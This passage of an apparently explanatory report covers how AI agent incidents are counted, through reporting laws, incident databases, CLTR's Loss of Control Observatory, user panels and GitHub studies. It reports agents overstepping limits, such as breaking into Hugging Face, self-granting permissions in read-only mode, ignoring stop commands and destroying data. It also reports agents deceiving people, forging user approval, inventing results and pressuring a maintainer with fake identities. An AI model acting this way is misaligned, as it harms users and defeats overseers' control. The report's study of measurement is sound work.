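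Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, however, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before the postponed rules apply. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

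California's threshold for reporting is very high. The law covers four kinds of critical safety incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights, if it leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents.

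None of these duties would clearly have covered the false tip. Nobody was hurt, the model did not deceive Anthropic, and the event took place in the United States, in a test of a general-purpose model. The deadlines also start only when the company learns of an incident. Had a duty applied, Anthropic's nine days would have met the 15-day limits and missed New York's 72-hour limit, depending on when the company determined that an incident had occurred. No deadline would have covered the 72 days before those nine. A company that searched its logs less often would therefore have fewer incidents to report.

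These laws might eventually produce fairly complete counts of the worst events, as compulsory reporting does for influenza deaths in children. They will provide little information about the less serious failures that make up most of what agents do wrong. Because California will publish only anonymised summaries, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a reported incident is already in a public database.

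### Why the counts are not rates

The AI Incident Database cites aviation as its model and notes that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Aviation death rates can be compared over time because airlines know how far they fly and crashes are hard to hide. AI incident databases have neither advantage. Their counts depend on how many agents are working, how often somebody notices a failure, whether a journalist writes about it, and how quickly an editor or a language model processes the story. A change in any of these can change the count even if agents behave the same way as before.

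A denominator turns a count of incidents into a rate, as in Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests. The three intrusions took place in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. But Claude could reach the outside world only where a configuration error had left internet access open. If such errors affected 1% of the runs, for example, the rate among those runs would be about one in 235. That rate would be better for judging how Claude behaves when it has access, while the rate across all runs is better for judging how risky the testing programme was.

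The numerator is just as uncertain. According to IST, OpenAI models took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and this is usually counted as one incident. The UK AI Security Institute published a single report on 17 unsanctioned actions in its own tests. Either case could be the larger, depending on whether the unit is an action or an incident.

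OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* partly corrects for growing news coverage by sorting stories into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of the total. This removes growth that affects every theme equally, but a theme's share also depends on how much coverage the other themes receive. If one theme stayed at 20 stories while the total rose from 100 to 200, its share would fall from 20% to 10%. A reader might conclude that the problem was receding when only coverage of other themes had grown.

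The AI Incident Database's maintainers accept much of the criticism. Paeth and colleagues reviewed the database and two independent sets of labels for its incidents, and concluded that some uncertainty about cause, severity, extent of harm and technical detail is unavoidable. They propose making the process more robust to missing facts. Atherton and McGregor instruct editors to distinguish allegations from established facts. These are good arguments for keeping uncertain cases in an archive, since waiting for proof would exclude most of them, but they don't justify using the archive to measure how common such cases are.

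### What incident reports are good for

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident reports, including preventing repeats, discovering new risks, evaluating safety measures and pricing insurance. The first two can start from a single case. For example, an engineer who reads about the Philadelphia tip can forbid an agent to submit forms without knowing how often such tips occur. Insurers need to know the frequency of incidents because a premium depends on the expected number of claims per customer. People who want to show that a safety measure works also need to know it, unless they can run an experiment.

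A single well-documented case can also show that a type of failure is possible. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. IST considers this the most concerning of the summer's cases, partly because the agent used social engineering, which has long worked on people.

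The value of a case depends on how much evidence survives. IST found that the summer's disclosures varied in detail, rated the Institute's the most comprehensive, and asked what a standard form should contain. It also wanted to see the exact prompts, which would help separate a model's behaviour from badly written instructions. In the Philadelphia case, for example, the published instructions show a gap in their wording. Article 73 would help investigators because it bars a provider from altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has informed the authorities. For an agent, this should mean keeping the model version, the instructions, the list of tools and the complete log, because a vendor may withdraw the model within months and nobody could then repeat the run.

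## The Loss of Control Observatory: counting what users report in public

Most agent failures never reach a newspaper or a regulator, but users often post screenshots of them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, collects such posts from the social network X through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method and its first five months of results, including 319 incidents found in 32 days of February and March 2026. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news stories, added 109 incident IDs from February to April, according to Atherton.

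The researchers were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the user or developer. Their case definition is wider and includes behaviour that is either misaligned or covert, so an agent that openly deletes files after its user forbids it can qualify. Cases can also involve AI that is not an agent, such as the chatbot Grok, which for months told a user about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. Counting only agent incidents would require sorting the cases again.

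### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The misbehaviour list alone had more than 1,000 keywords, including technical terms such as "reward hacking" and everyday ones such as "lie" and "rogue". Words like "yikes" counted as signs of alarm.

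A cheap language model then removed posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming. The researchers told it to keep borderline posts, because a better model, Claude Opus 4.6, would read what remained. Claude read the text and images of each post and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, with instructions to pick the lower score when unsure and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. Posts that scored 5 or more went on to the last step, which removed duplicates.

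| Stage | Number remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Search of X, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 3,391,950 posts | |
| Pre-screen | 183,420 posts | 5.4% |
| Score of 5 or more | 895 posts | 0.49% |
| Removal of duplicates | 698 incidents | 78% |

Most of the 698 incidents only just qualified. Claude gave 516 of them a score of 5, the minimum, which means the evidence was clear but partial, the behaviour was minor, or there was some doubt about credibility. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. With a threshold of 6, the total would have been 182.

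Removing duplicates was essential because a single story can account for many posts. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about one case, in which an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored repeated commands to stop. The researchers merged posts with similar descriptions, then merged groups that involved the same product and the same type of action within 60 days. They also reviewed every group of three or more posts, apparently with help from Claude, which they list as the tool for this step.

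The review fixed some mistakes but introduced others. It correctly separated six deletions by Claude that happened to different users on different dates. But it also split five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents, even though the researchers describe two of the posts as later reports of events already on the list and a third as a round-up of failures by several companies' agents. One of the Replit events, the deletion of a production database, appears to be a case that made the news in July 2025, three months before the collection period began. These mistakes affect only a few incidents, but they show that the observatory dates an incident by when somebody posts about it.

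### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The incident that scored 8 took place in February 2026. An agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that attacked him and accused him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". The agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not been written to provoke such an attack.

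The evidence is unusually good, because the blog post was public and Shambaugh published his own account. It is weakest on the owner's role, since outsiders cannot easily confirm that the released instructions were complete or that the owner did not encourage the attack in some other way. The case is also an odd fit for the top of a list of covert behaviour, because the agent attacked Shambaugh in public. Some posts reported that the agent had resubmitted its code under a different persona, which would be closer to concealment.

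Most other cases depend on a screenshot. In one, OpenAI's Codex noted in its reasoning that it was in read-only mode, then gave itself more permissions and wrote a file anyway. In another, Claude generated a message approving the release of a website, acted on it, and later claimed the user had written the message.

Several of the published examples rely partly on a model's confession. One coding agent, confronted about invented results, reportedly said it had made them up "so you'd stop being angry". A model may produce a plausible confession when accused, whether or not it is true. Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise caution about cases that rest on a model's written reasoning, and confessions call for at least as much caution.

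The most harmful cases are not the clearest examples of scheming. Claude Code ran a command that destroyed a company's production systems, including 2.5 years of student submissions. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent tokens worth about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for a small sum. The researchers accept that misunderstood instructions or consequences might explain such cases better than a hidden goal. The distinction may not matter to a user who has lost the data, but a developer would need a different remedy for each cause.

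### The trend since October 2025

The researchers counted 65 incidents between 12 October and 12 November 2025 and 319 between 9 February and 12 March 2026, 4.9 times as many. Posts that passed the pre-screen grew by a factor of only 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449. Posts that combined any mention of AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3, although an appendix to the paper gives 1.39.

Chance can't realistically explain an increase of this size. A regression over the whole period puts growth at about 47% a month. When the researchers added the two comparison series to the regression, the remaining growth was about 27% a month. General discussion of AI's faults may therefore account for part of the increase, but not all of it.

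CLTR has since published further counts. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on CLTR's August update, gives the figures for June, July and early August.

| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

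Incidents nearly doubled from June to July, which news coverage emphasised, but this only returned the daily average to its level in February and March. June's average had been about half that. The 30 days to 7 August set a record, about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. Readers who saw only the first paper and the July headline might miss the drop in between and picture a steady climb.

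The reported total of 1,664 incidents is probably a running count that includes incidents from 2025, since CLTR's series begins in October of that year. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn of growing risks* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents "in 2026", and Sina's headline also assigns 1,664 to that year. However, Sina's article describes 1,664 as the number identified by 9 August, without giving a start date. If the total includes the original 698, CLTR found 966 more in the following 150 days, or 6.4 a day.

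### From reports to behaviour

Like the counts in news-based databases, the observatory's count depends on use and reporting as well as on behaviour. The expected count is

$$C = E \times r \times q$$

where *E* is the amount of use, *r* is the number of incidents per unit of use, and *q* is the share of incidents that users post and the observatory finds. Only *r* describes how agents behave. If use grew *k* times between the first month and the last, and *q* grew *m* times, then *r* grew by

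$$\frac{4.9}{k \times m}$$

The table shows the result for several values of *k*, first with *q* unchanged and then with *q* up by half.

| Growth in use (*k*) | Change in incidents per unit of use, *q* unchanged | Change if *q* rose by half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | × 4.9 | × 3.3 |
| 2 | × 2.5 | × 1.6 |
| 3 | × 1.6 | × 1.1 |
| 5 | × 0.98 | × 0.65 |
| 10 | × 0.49 | × 0.33 |

If use grew fivefold, agents misbehaved about as often per unit of use in March as in October. If it grew tenfold, they misbehaved half as often. Nobody has published this growth factor, *k*, for all agents over the period, but Claude Code's user base alone doubled between January and mid-February, so *k* could plausibly be well above 2 over the whole five months. OpenClaw, which features in the two best-known incidents, was released in November 2025, so it can have added almost nothing to the first month's count.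 Separate counts for each product would show how much of the increase came from new products rather than those already in use in October.

The comparison with other posts on X does not solve this problem. It accounts well for changes that affect the whole network, such as an influx of users or a change in which posts a search returns, because these would also raise the number of negative posts about AI. But people who let agents edit their files write only a small share of those negative posts. The number of these people could grow fivefold with little effect on the comparison series.

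Who posts can matter as much as how many people post. X has many software developers and AI enthusiasts, who are more likely than other users to recognise odd behaviour and know how to document it. Bank employees would probably break confidentiality rules by posting a transcript from work. If more independent developers started using agents while use inside banks stayed the same, *q* would rise. Users may also have learned that claims need a transcript to be convincing. More screenshots would mean more posts scoring 5 or above, even if agents behaved as before.

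The data for the early months may also be incomplete. Sina dates the observatory's founding to February 2026 and Eastern Eye dates the start of monitoring to November 2025, but the data begin in October. If the researchers collected the earliest posts later, they would have missed any that users had already deleted. That would undercount the first month's reports and exaggerate the growth.

### Publicity and the July increase

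Publicity could have raised the July count in particular. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport quotes a technology reporter who called the attack one of the first real examples of "a loss-of-control scenario". Similar disclosures from Anthropic and Meta followed.

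Such news can increase the count in at least two ways. People may post about incidents they would otherwise have ignored, such as a deleted folder. They may also describe incidents in the language of the news, and "rogue", "escape", "sandbox" and "out of control" are all among the observatory's search terms. A post that says an agent "went rogue" is more likely to reach the scoring stage than one that says it "messed up my repo", even if the agent did the same thing in both cases. Merging duplicates would not remove this effect, because the extra posts describe different events.

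However, InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports that CLTR found the share of more serious cases had also risen. If publicity had only encouraged people to post trivial complaints, that share should have fallen. But the July news was about agents that deceived people and broke into systems, so it may have encouraged reports of the behaviour that CLTR considers serious.

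The observatory could use the posts it already has to test whether publicity or more frequent misbehavior caused the increase. If publicity caused it, the daily count should jump soon after a major story and then fade, and more of the new posts should describe events from weeks or months earlier. If agents were misbehaving more often, the increase should follow the release of a new model or product and be concentrated among its users. Researchers would also need the date of each event, which many posts probably don't include.

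### Classifier error when incidents are rare

Fewer than one in 200 screened posts scored 5 or more, so even a low error rate would make a large share of Claude's flags wrong. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.3% of the 183,420 screened posts, about 550 of the 895 flags would have been false, leaving about 345 correct ones.

A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, allows for both kinds of error. It uses the classifier's sensitivity (*Se*) and its specificity (*Sp*), the share of posts without a true case that it correctly rejects. If *p* is the share of posts it flagged, the estimated true share is

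$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Here *p* is 895 ÷ 183,420, or 0.488%. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report neither sensitivity nor specificity, so the next table uses an assumed sensitivity of 80% and four possible values of specificity.

| Specificity | False posts among the 895 | Estimated true cases among screened posts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1,119 |
| 99.9% | 183 | 891 |
| 99.7% | 549 | 433 |
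| 99.5% | all of them | none |

Specificity affects the estimate far more than sensitivity does. Lowering specificity from 99.9% to 99.7% cuts the estimate by more than half. With specificity at 99.7%, raising the assumed sensitivity from 80% to 90% would lower the estimate only from 433 to about 384. The correction covers only the scoring stage, so it cannot recover cases that the keyword search or the pre-screen missed.

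The researchers tested Claude on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their joint score was 0.77, the highest of nine models. This is a good result for a difficult judgment, but 52 posts are far too few to establish a specificity of 99.7%. Even if none of the 52 had been a true case and Claude had rejected them all, its false-positive rate could have been as high as about 6% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ 52). Showing that the rate is below 0.3% would take about 1,000 such posts without an error.

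The weighted kappa is also a poor measure of the count's accuracy. It treats a 4 and a 5 as almost the same score, but only posts that score at least 5 count as incidents. Since 74% of the incidents scored exactly 5, slightly stricter scoring could remove most of them while barely changing the kappa. Choosing the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also slightly overstates how well that model would do on new posts. Small tests like this are common. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts classified 10 incidents for comparison with eight models.

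The trend provides some information that the test does not. In the first month, the 65 incidents were only 0.21% of the screened posts. A constant false-positive rate of 0.3% would have produced about 93 false cases that month, more than the total recorded, so the rate must have been lower then. A constant rate would also make the growth look smaller than it was. If the rate were 0.1%, about 31 of the first month's cases and 53 of the last month's would be false. Removing them leaves 34 and 266, a nearly eightfold increase.

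More seriously, the error rate itself may have risen. As more people posted screenshots of agents at work, a larger share of the screened posts may have resembled incidents without being incidents. In the extreme case, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.6% would produce nearly the whole trend with hardly any real incidents. That is implausible because others have documented some of the cases well, but a smaller rise could still exaggerate the trend.

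Estimating how many flagged posts are false would take fairly little work, because the observatory can check those posts directly without reviewing thousands of rejected ones. If experts reviewed a random 300 of the 895, they could estimate the share of true cases to within about five percentage points. Smaller samples from each month would show whether that share had changed. Finding the cases that Claude missed would be harder, but the posts that scored 3 or 4 would be a sensible place to start.

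### The comparison with reports of drug reactions

Shaffer Shane and colleagues anticipate many of these objections. They list growth in use, changes in reporting and more capable models as possible reasons for the increase, and they acknowledge that the method cannot reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme. They still argue that the counts can indicate whether misbehaviour is becoming more or less common. This is too optimistic without a measure of use, because the same count could result whether the rate of misbehaviour rose fourfold or fell by half.

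The researchers point out that users cannot doctor a shared chatbot link. Screenshots are easier to fake, but they capture agents working outside a chat window, which links usually don't. The researchers instructed Claude to mark down jokes, advertisements and implausible claims, and they suggest contacting the person who posted before giving a case more weight.

They also compare their method with the Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report suspected drug reactions to the UK's medicines regulator. The regulator cannot be sure that every report is reliable, but the reports are still valuable together. The comparison supports using public posts to discover new problems. A handful of similar reports about a new drug can justify an investigation even if some are mistaken, and the same applies to a new coding agent. The comparison gives less support to the trend, because a drug regulator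 can usually find out how many prescriptions doctors wrote, while CLTR has no equivalent figure for agents. People who fill in a Yellow Card also have less to gain from a dramatic story than people who post on X.

The observatory could borrow a method that drug-safety researchers use for data without a good denominator. They check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Suppose deletions account for 40 of 100 reports about one coding agent and 60 of 600 reports about its rivals. That fourfold difference, 40% against 10%, would be a good reason to examine how the agent handles deletion. A general rise in use or in willingness to post would not affect the comparison. Publicity about one type of failure in one product would still distort it, so the months after the OpenClaw email story would be a bad time to compare OpenClaw's deletions with those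 of other agents.

### Other platforms, infrastructure traces and company records

The researchers want to add sources such as Reddit and GitHub. This would make the observatory less dependent on X's users and might reveal failures in consumer products that developers rarely use. It would also immediately raise the total, so the observatory would need to keep publishing a separate count for X. GitHub would be especially useful because it can preserve the agent's code changes alongside complaints about them.

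Network traffic could provide evidence that doesn't depend on users. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) drew on 14 expert interviews to rate 12 kinds of observable trace. It rated user transcripts highly for both feasibility and value, although this is not an independent endorsement because Shaffer Shane advised the project. It also rated traffic between agents and the companies that run AI models as high in value. An advanced agent that doesn't run on local hardware has to send each step of its reasoning through one of a few cloud providers, so unexpected traffic could reveal an agent operating where nobody had authorised one.

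Bollinger and colleagues are less consistent about who could do this monitoring. They claim that outsiders could do it without privileged access, but acknowledge that the cloud providers are the ones who can see the traffic. They rate detecting agents that copy themselves across infrastructure as low in feasibility for outsiders and high for a body with regulatory access. They have not tested any of these methods on a confirmed case. Authorised agents send traffic to the same providers all day, so an alarm for rogue agents would have the same rare-event problem as Claude's scores. The researchers regard open-source methods as a complement to other evidence.

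Companies' own records may contain many more cases. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. The companies' episodes include internal tests and may be defined differently, so dividing their number by CLTR's count would not give a sound estimate of how many incidents go unreported.

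The News International reports that CLTR wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, and governments to have emergency powers to restrict an AI service temporarily when a severe incident occurs. An emergency decision would depend on the evidence about a particular case, so the monthly count would be of little help. For measuring trends, disclosure would be most useful if companies published how many sessions they searched as well as how many incidents they found.

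## Volunteer internet panels: following the same people and agents over time

The posts that CLTR counts come mostly from people whose agents misbehaved. A panel enrols its members in advance and records their ordinary days too, which gives researchers the denominator CLTR lacks for calculating how often agents misbehave. The National Internet Observatory (NIO) at Northeastern University runs such a panel for Americans' web use. Its browser extension went into use in November 2022. According to NIO's *For Researchers* page, about 10,000 people have taken part, and 2,000 to 3,000 are currently active.

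The National Internet Observatory (NIO) follows people rather than agents, but a panel of agent users would face many of the same choices. *Beyond APIs* (2026), NIO's tutorial for academics, lists members' conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini among the data that researchers can now apply for.

### Joining, recording and access

Anyone aged 18 or over who lives in the United States can join the National Internet Observatory (NIO). Quintana Mathé writes in *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet* that NIO finds members through online advertisements, at an average cost of about $50 per participant. Enrolment takes 10 to 20 minutes. According to its *Join Today!* page, NIO offers members $10 for using one of its apps for 30 days, or $15 for using more than one. Members can earn another $1 to $3 for each survey they complete.

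The consent form includes seven comprehension questions. One asks whether it is true that NIO cannot guarantee to hide a member's identity completely. People must get at least five right to enrol, and anyone who gets fewer has to answer all seven again.

The browser extension records which pages a member visits, which tab is active and whether the member is at the computer. On some sites, including Google, YouTube and ChatGPT, it also copies what the page displayed. The phone apps record which other apps a member opens and for how long. According to the National Internet Observatory's *FAQ*, the extension ignores private browsing windows. This sensibly lets members keep some browsing to themselves, but the missing hours are not a random sample. People who donated agent logs would presumably also pause the recording before giving an agent an embarrassing task.

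NIO identifies members by number instead of name. It can't remove every clue to their identity, since a member may search for their own name, so it keeps all individual records on its own servers. Researchers must work at an academic institution, complete ethics training and justify their project, and their institution must sign a data use agreement. Staff check every table and graph before it leaves the system, and each result must cover at least 30 people. Members can leave at any time, but NIO indefinitely keeps the data it has already collected from them.

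Once such a panel exists, researchers can repeat a study quickly. Quintana Mathé reports that NIO repeated a well-known study of partisan news in Google Search within a few weeks, while the original had taken years, and reached the same main findings with about three times as many users.

The Security Behavior Observatory at Carnegie Mellon University collected more detailed data from fewer people. Between 2014 and 2019 it used software installed on volunteers' home computers to record browsing, system events, updates and installed programs. *What breach?* (2020) used the browsing records of 505 of these volunteers. This approach would suit agents better in one respect, because software with access to the whole computer can record a coding agent that runs in a terminal window, which a browser extension cannot do. Such software is also far more intrusive, and many people would refuse it.

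### Who joins, and what weighting can fix

Quintana Mathé compared roughly 6,500 active members, apparently in late 2024, with national figures. The political figures come from a 2020 election survey.

| | NIO members | National figure |
|---|---|---|
| High school education or less | 17% | 38% |
| Aged 65 or over | 7% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 19% |
| Black | 20% | 14% |
| Liberal, to any degree | 46% | 33% |
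| Conservative, to any degree | 26% | 40% |

Weighting corrects such gaps by counting some members more heavily than others. To match the national age figure, each member aged 65 or over would count as 3.1 people (22 ÷ 7) and each younger member as 0.84 (78 ÷ 93). The cost is precision, because the results then depend heavily on a small group. A standard approximation for the effective sample size, where $w_i$ is the weight of member $i$, is

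$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Weighting 2,500 members by age alone gives an effective sample size of about 1,860. Also weighting by education would reduce this to about 1,400 if age and education were unrelated. Quintana Mathé mentions weighting only as a possibility, alongside a plan to recruit a smaller random sample for comparison with the volunteers.

The random sample would be valuable because weights can correct only for measured characteristics. Many of NIO's members are professional survey takers. Giving more weight to the few retired people who agreed to install tracking software won't make them resemble the many who would have refused.

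It also matters which population the weights should match. Between January and mid-September 2024, 31.4% of NIO members with at least seven days of data used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot. This probably overstates use among all adults, because ChatGPT use generally falls with age and the panel has too few older people. For a study of AI users, however, having fewer older people may be correct. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed only people who had used an AI assistant in the past month, and argues that weighting them to match all adults would make them look more like non-users. It instead used adoption rates from other surveys to build a profile of AI users to match. A panel of agent users would need a similar profile, and the natural way to get one would be to ask a random sample of adults whether they use agents.

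### Fixed, rotating and refreshed panels

A fixed panel keeps its original members until the study ends. A rotating panel replaces a set share of its members every round. Cantwell's *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys* describes rotation as a compromise between keeping everyone and drawing a new sample each time. A refreshed panel keeps people for as long as they will stay and occasionally adds new members. The Korea Media Panel Survey, an official survey of media use, added new members in 2019. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) describes how the survey also weights for attrition by modelling which members were likely to respond.

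NIO loses about 21% of its members a month. If that rate held, half would remain after three months and 6% after a year. The true one-year figure is probably higher, because the least committed members tend to leave early, but NIO still has to keep recruiting to stay the same size.

Members who stay may change because somebody is observing them. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning, or time-in-sample bias. A person who donates agent logs might start reading permission prompts more carefully, and incidents would then fall among panel members but not among other users. The Korean survey's weights don't correct for conditioning. Researchers with a rotating panel can at least look for it by comparing new members with members who joined a year earlier, using data from the same month. If the two groups have similar backgrounds and use similar agents but differ in how often they interrupt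 those agents, conditioning is a likely cause. Selective attrition is another, since people who had a bad experience may have stopped using agents and left the panel.

Researchers accept these problems because following the same members makes changes much easier to detect. Suppose each round measures $n$ members, and a share $P$ of them also took part in the previous round. The measurement has variance $\sigma^2$ across members, and a member's results in the two rounds have correlation $\rho$. With two fresh samples, each average has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the difference between them has variance $2\sigma^2/n$. With shared members, someone who scores unusually high in one round tends to do so in the next, and part of that peculiarity cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other:

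$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}_2 - \bar{y}_1) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,(1 - P\rho)$$

With $n$ = 1,000 and $\sigma$ = 1, fresh samples give a variance of 0.002 and a standard error of 0.045. If the panel keeps 75% of its members and the correlation is 0.8, the variance falls to 0.002 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.0008 and the standard error to 0.028. Fresh samples would need 2,500 members in each round to reach the same standard error.

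But overlap increases the variance of an average over both rounds to $(\sigma^2/2n)(1 + P\rho)$. In the same example, the standard error is 0.022 with fresh samples and 0.028 with the panel. An observatory should therefore draw new members each round if its main goal is to estimate the year's incident rate, and keep the same members if its main goal is to measure the trend.

The advantage could be smaller with agents. If a new model changed each agent's behaviour so much that the correlation fell to 0.2, the standard error would be 0.041, only slightly smaller than with fresh samples. The formula also assumes that members vary independently, so it understates the uncertainty when many of the agents share a model.

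### Donated logs and the people named in them

An observatory could ask users or firms to donate their agents' logs. The logs would include failures that no user noticed and all the sessions in which nothing went wrong. *GESIS Surf* (2026), an open-source browser extension and server for long-term browsing studies, could save a new panel some programming, although collecting logs from agents outside the browser would require other software.

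Consent is harder to get for agent logs than for browsing data. If an agent answers a member's email, its log contains messages from people who have never heard of the study. A coding agent's log may include a colleague's name or a customer's address. A firm can agree to share its agents' records, but its customers have not agreed, and they cannot withdraw from a study they don't know about. NIO's rule that each result must cover at least 30 people would protect them when researchers publish, but the researchers would still hold their messages.

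Software on the member's own computer could remove all the text and send only the name of each tool, the time of the call, and whether the user stopped the agent. Researchers could then count tool calls and interruptions, but they couldn't tell whether an agent deleted a file when the task didn't require it. A classifier running on the same computer could read the full log and send only its results, but researchers would have to trust them. To check the classifier, they could ask some members to share full logs with other people's details removed. Those members would probably do less sensitive work than the rest, so the classifier's error rate on their logs might not hold for a hospital or a bank.

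### GPTracker: following public agents

Researchers can also follow agents directly, if the agents are public. *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) followed GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can equip with instructions, files and tools and publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. The store's front page displayed only about 200 GPTs, so the researchers searched the store every two weeks for each of the 10,000 most common English words. If a known GPT was missing from the results, they visited its address to see whether it still existed. In 16 rounds between March and October 2024, their collection grew from 511,479 to 755,297 GPTs.

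Most of these GPTs barely count as agents. More than 94% of ordinary GPTs could browse the web, but fewer than 3% could connect to an outside service. The study is more useful here for its method than for describing today's agents.

Shen and colleagues identified 2,051 GPTs that broke OpenAI's rules, for example by offering help with hacking or fraud. A language model scored each GPT's name, description and suggested questions, and two people had to agree on each case. On 11 September the researchers reported the 1,804 they had found by then, and by the round of 25 September, 1,316 of them (73%) had disappeared. Given the timing, OpenAI probably removed most of these in response. In general, though, a GPT can also disappear because its builder deleted it or made it private. Because the rounds were two weeks apart, the date of any removal is also uncertain by up to two weeks.

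Five builders published a new rule-breaking GPT after losing an old one. One had created "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" in May. It disappeared around the end of July, and on 3 August the same builder published "Vortex GPT". The true number of builders is probably higher than five, because the researchers matched builders by account and so missed anyone who came back under a new one. They also missed anyone who chose a more innocent name and description.

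Updates are harder to follow than removals. The store displayed only the date of a GPT's latest update, so several changes between rounds looked like one. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024), which used two independent listings, found that only 25% of GPTs had received any update. But a GPT can change even if its builder does nothing, because OpenAI can replace the model it runs on.

### When an updated agent is still the same member

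The first section suggested treating a deployment as the same one while its owner and job stay the same. Under this rule, Vortex GPT was a single panel member that was absent for a few days, whereas the store's identifiers would show one member leaving and another joining. If OpenAI removed 100 GPTs and builders re-created 40 of them, a panel that relied on the store's identifiers would show 100 permanent removals, while one that tracked owner and job would show only 60. A regulator who wanted to know whether removal works would need the second figure.

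*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) uses both kinds of rule. The study searched 196,938 active GitHub projects for automated workflows that call a coding agent, for instance to review every proposed change, and found them in 6,345. A workflow file keeps its identifier when someone edits or renames it, but gets a new one if someone deletes and re-creates it. A project, however, counts as using agents as long as it has any workflow that calls one, even if one workflow replaces another.

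Under this second rule, 10% of projects stopped using agents within a month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. These projects would make a more stable panel than NIO's members. The table applies the variance formula to both, with 1,000 members in each round, $\sigma$ = 1 and a correlation of 0.8. It assumes that NIO's monthly losses are constant and that new members replace everyone who leaves.

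| Panel | Time between rounds | Share retained | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | any | 0% | 0.045 |
| NIO members | 3 months | 49% | 0.035 |
| NIO members | 12 months | 6% | 0.044 |
| GitHub projects with agents | 3 months | 80% | 0.027 |
| GitHub projects with agents | 12 months | 56% | 0.033 |

A correlation of 0.8 over a whole year is optimistic, so the true gain at 12 months would be smaller. Some departures are also artificial, because Ogenrwot and colleagues' software records a project as having given up agents if it moves its workflow to a shared file elsewhere. Projects don't leave independently, either. On 13 September 2026, 32 related projects for the R programming language stopped, which an analyst should probably treat as one decision rather than 32.

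Sometimes two versions of an agent run at once. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic updated its Research agent, it kept the old version running and moved traffic across gradually to avoid interrupting work in progress. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed a team that had to keep old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break its agent. A panel can handle this by giving each deployment a permanent identifier, giving each version its own identifier, and recording what share of the work each version does. The deployment then remains a single panel member, and researchers can still compare its versions.

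### Moltbook: are the members agents at all?

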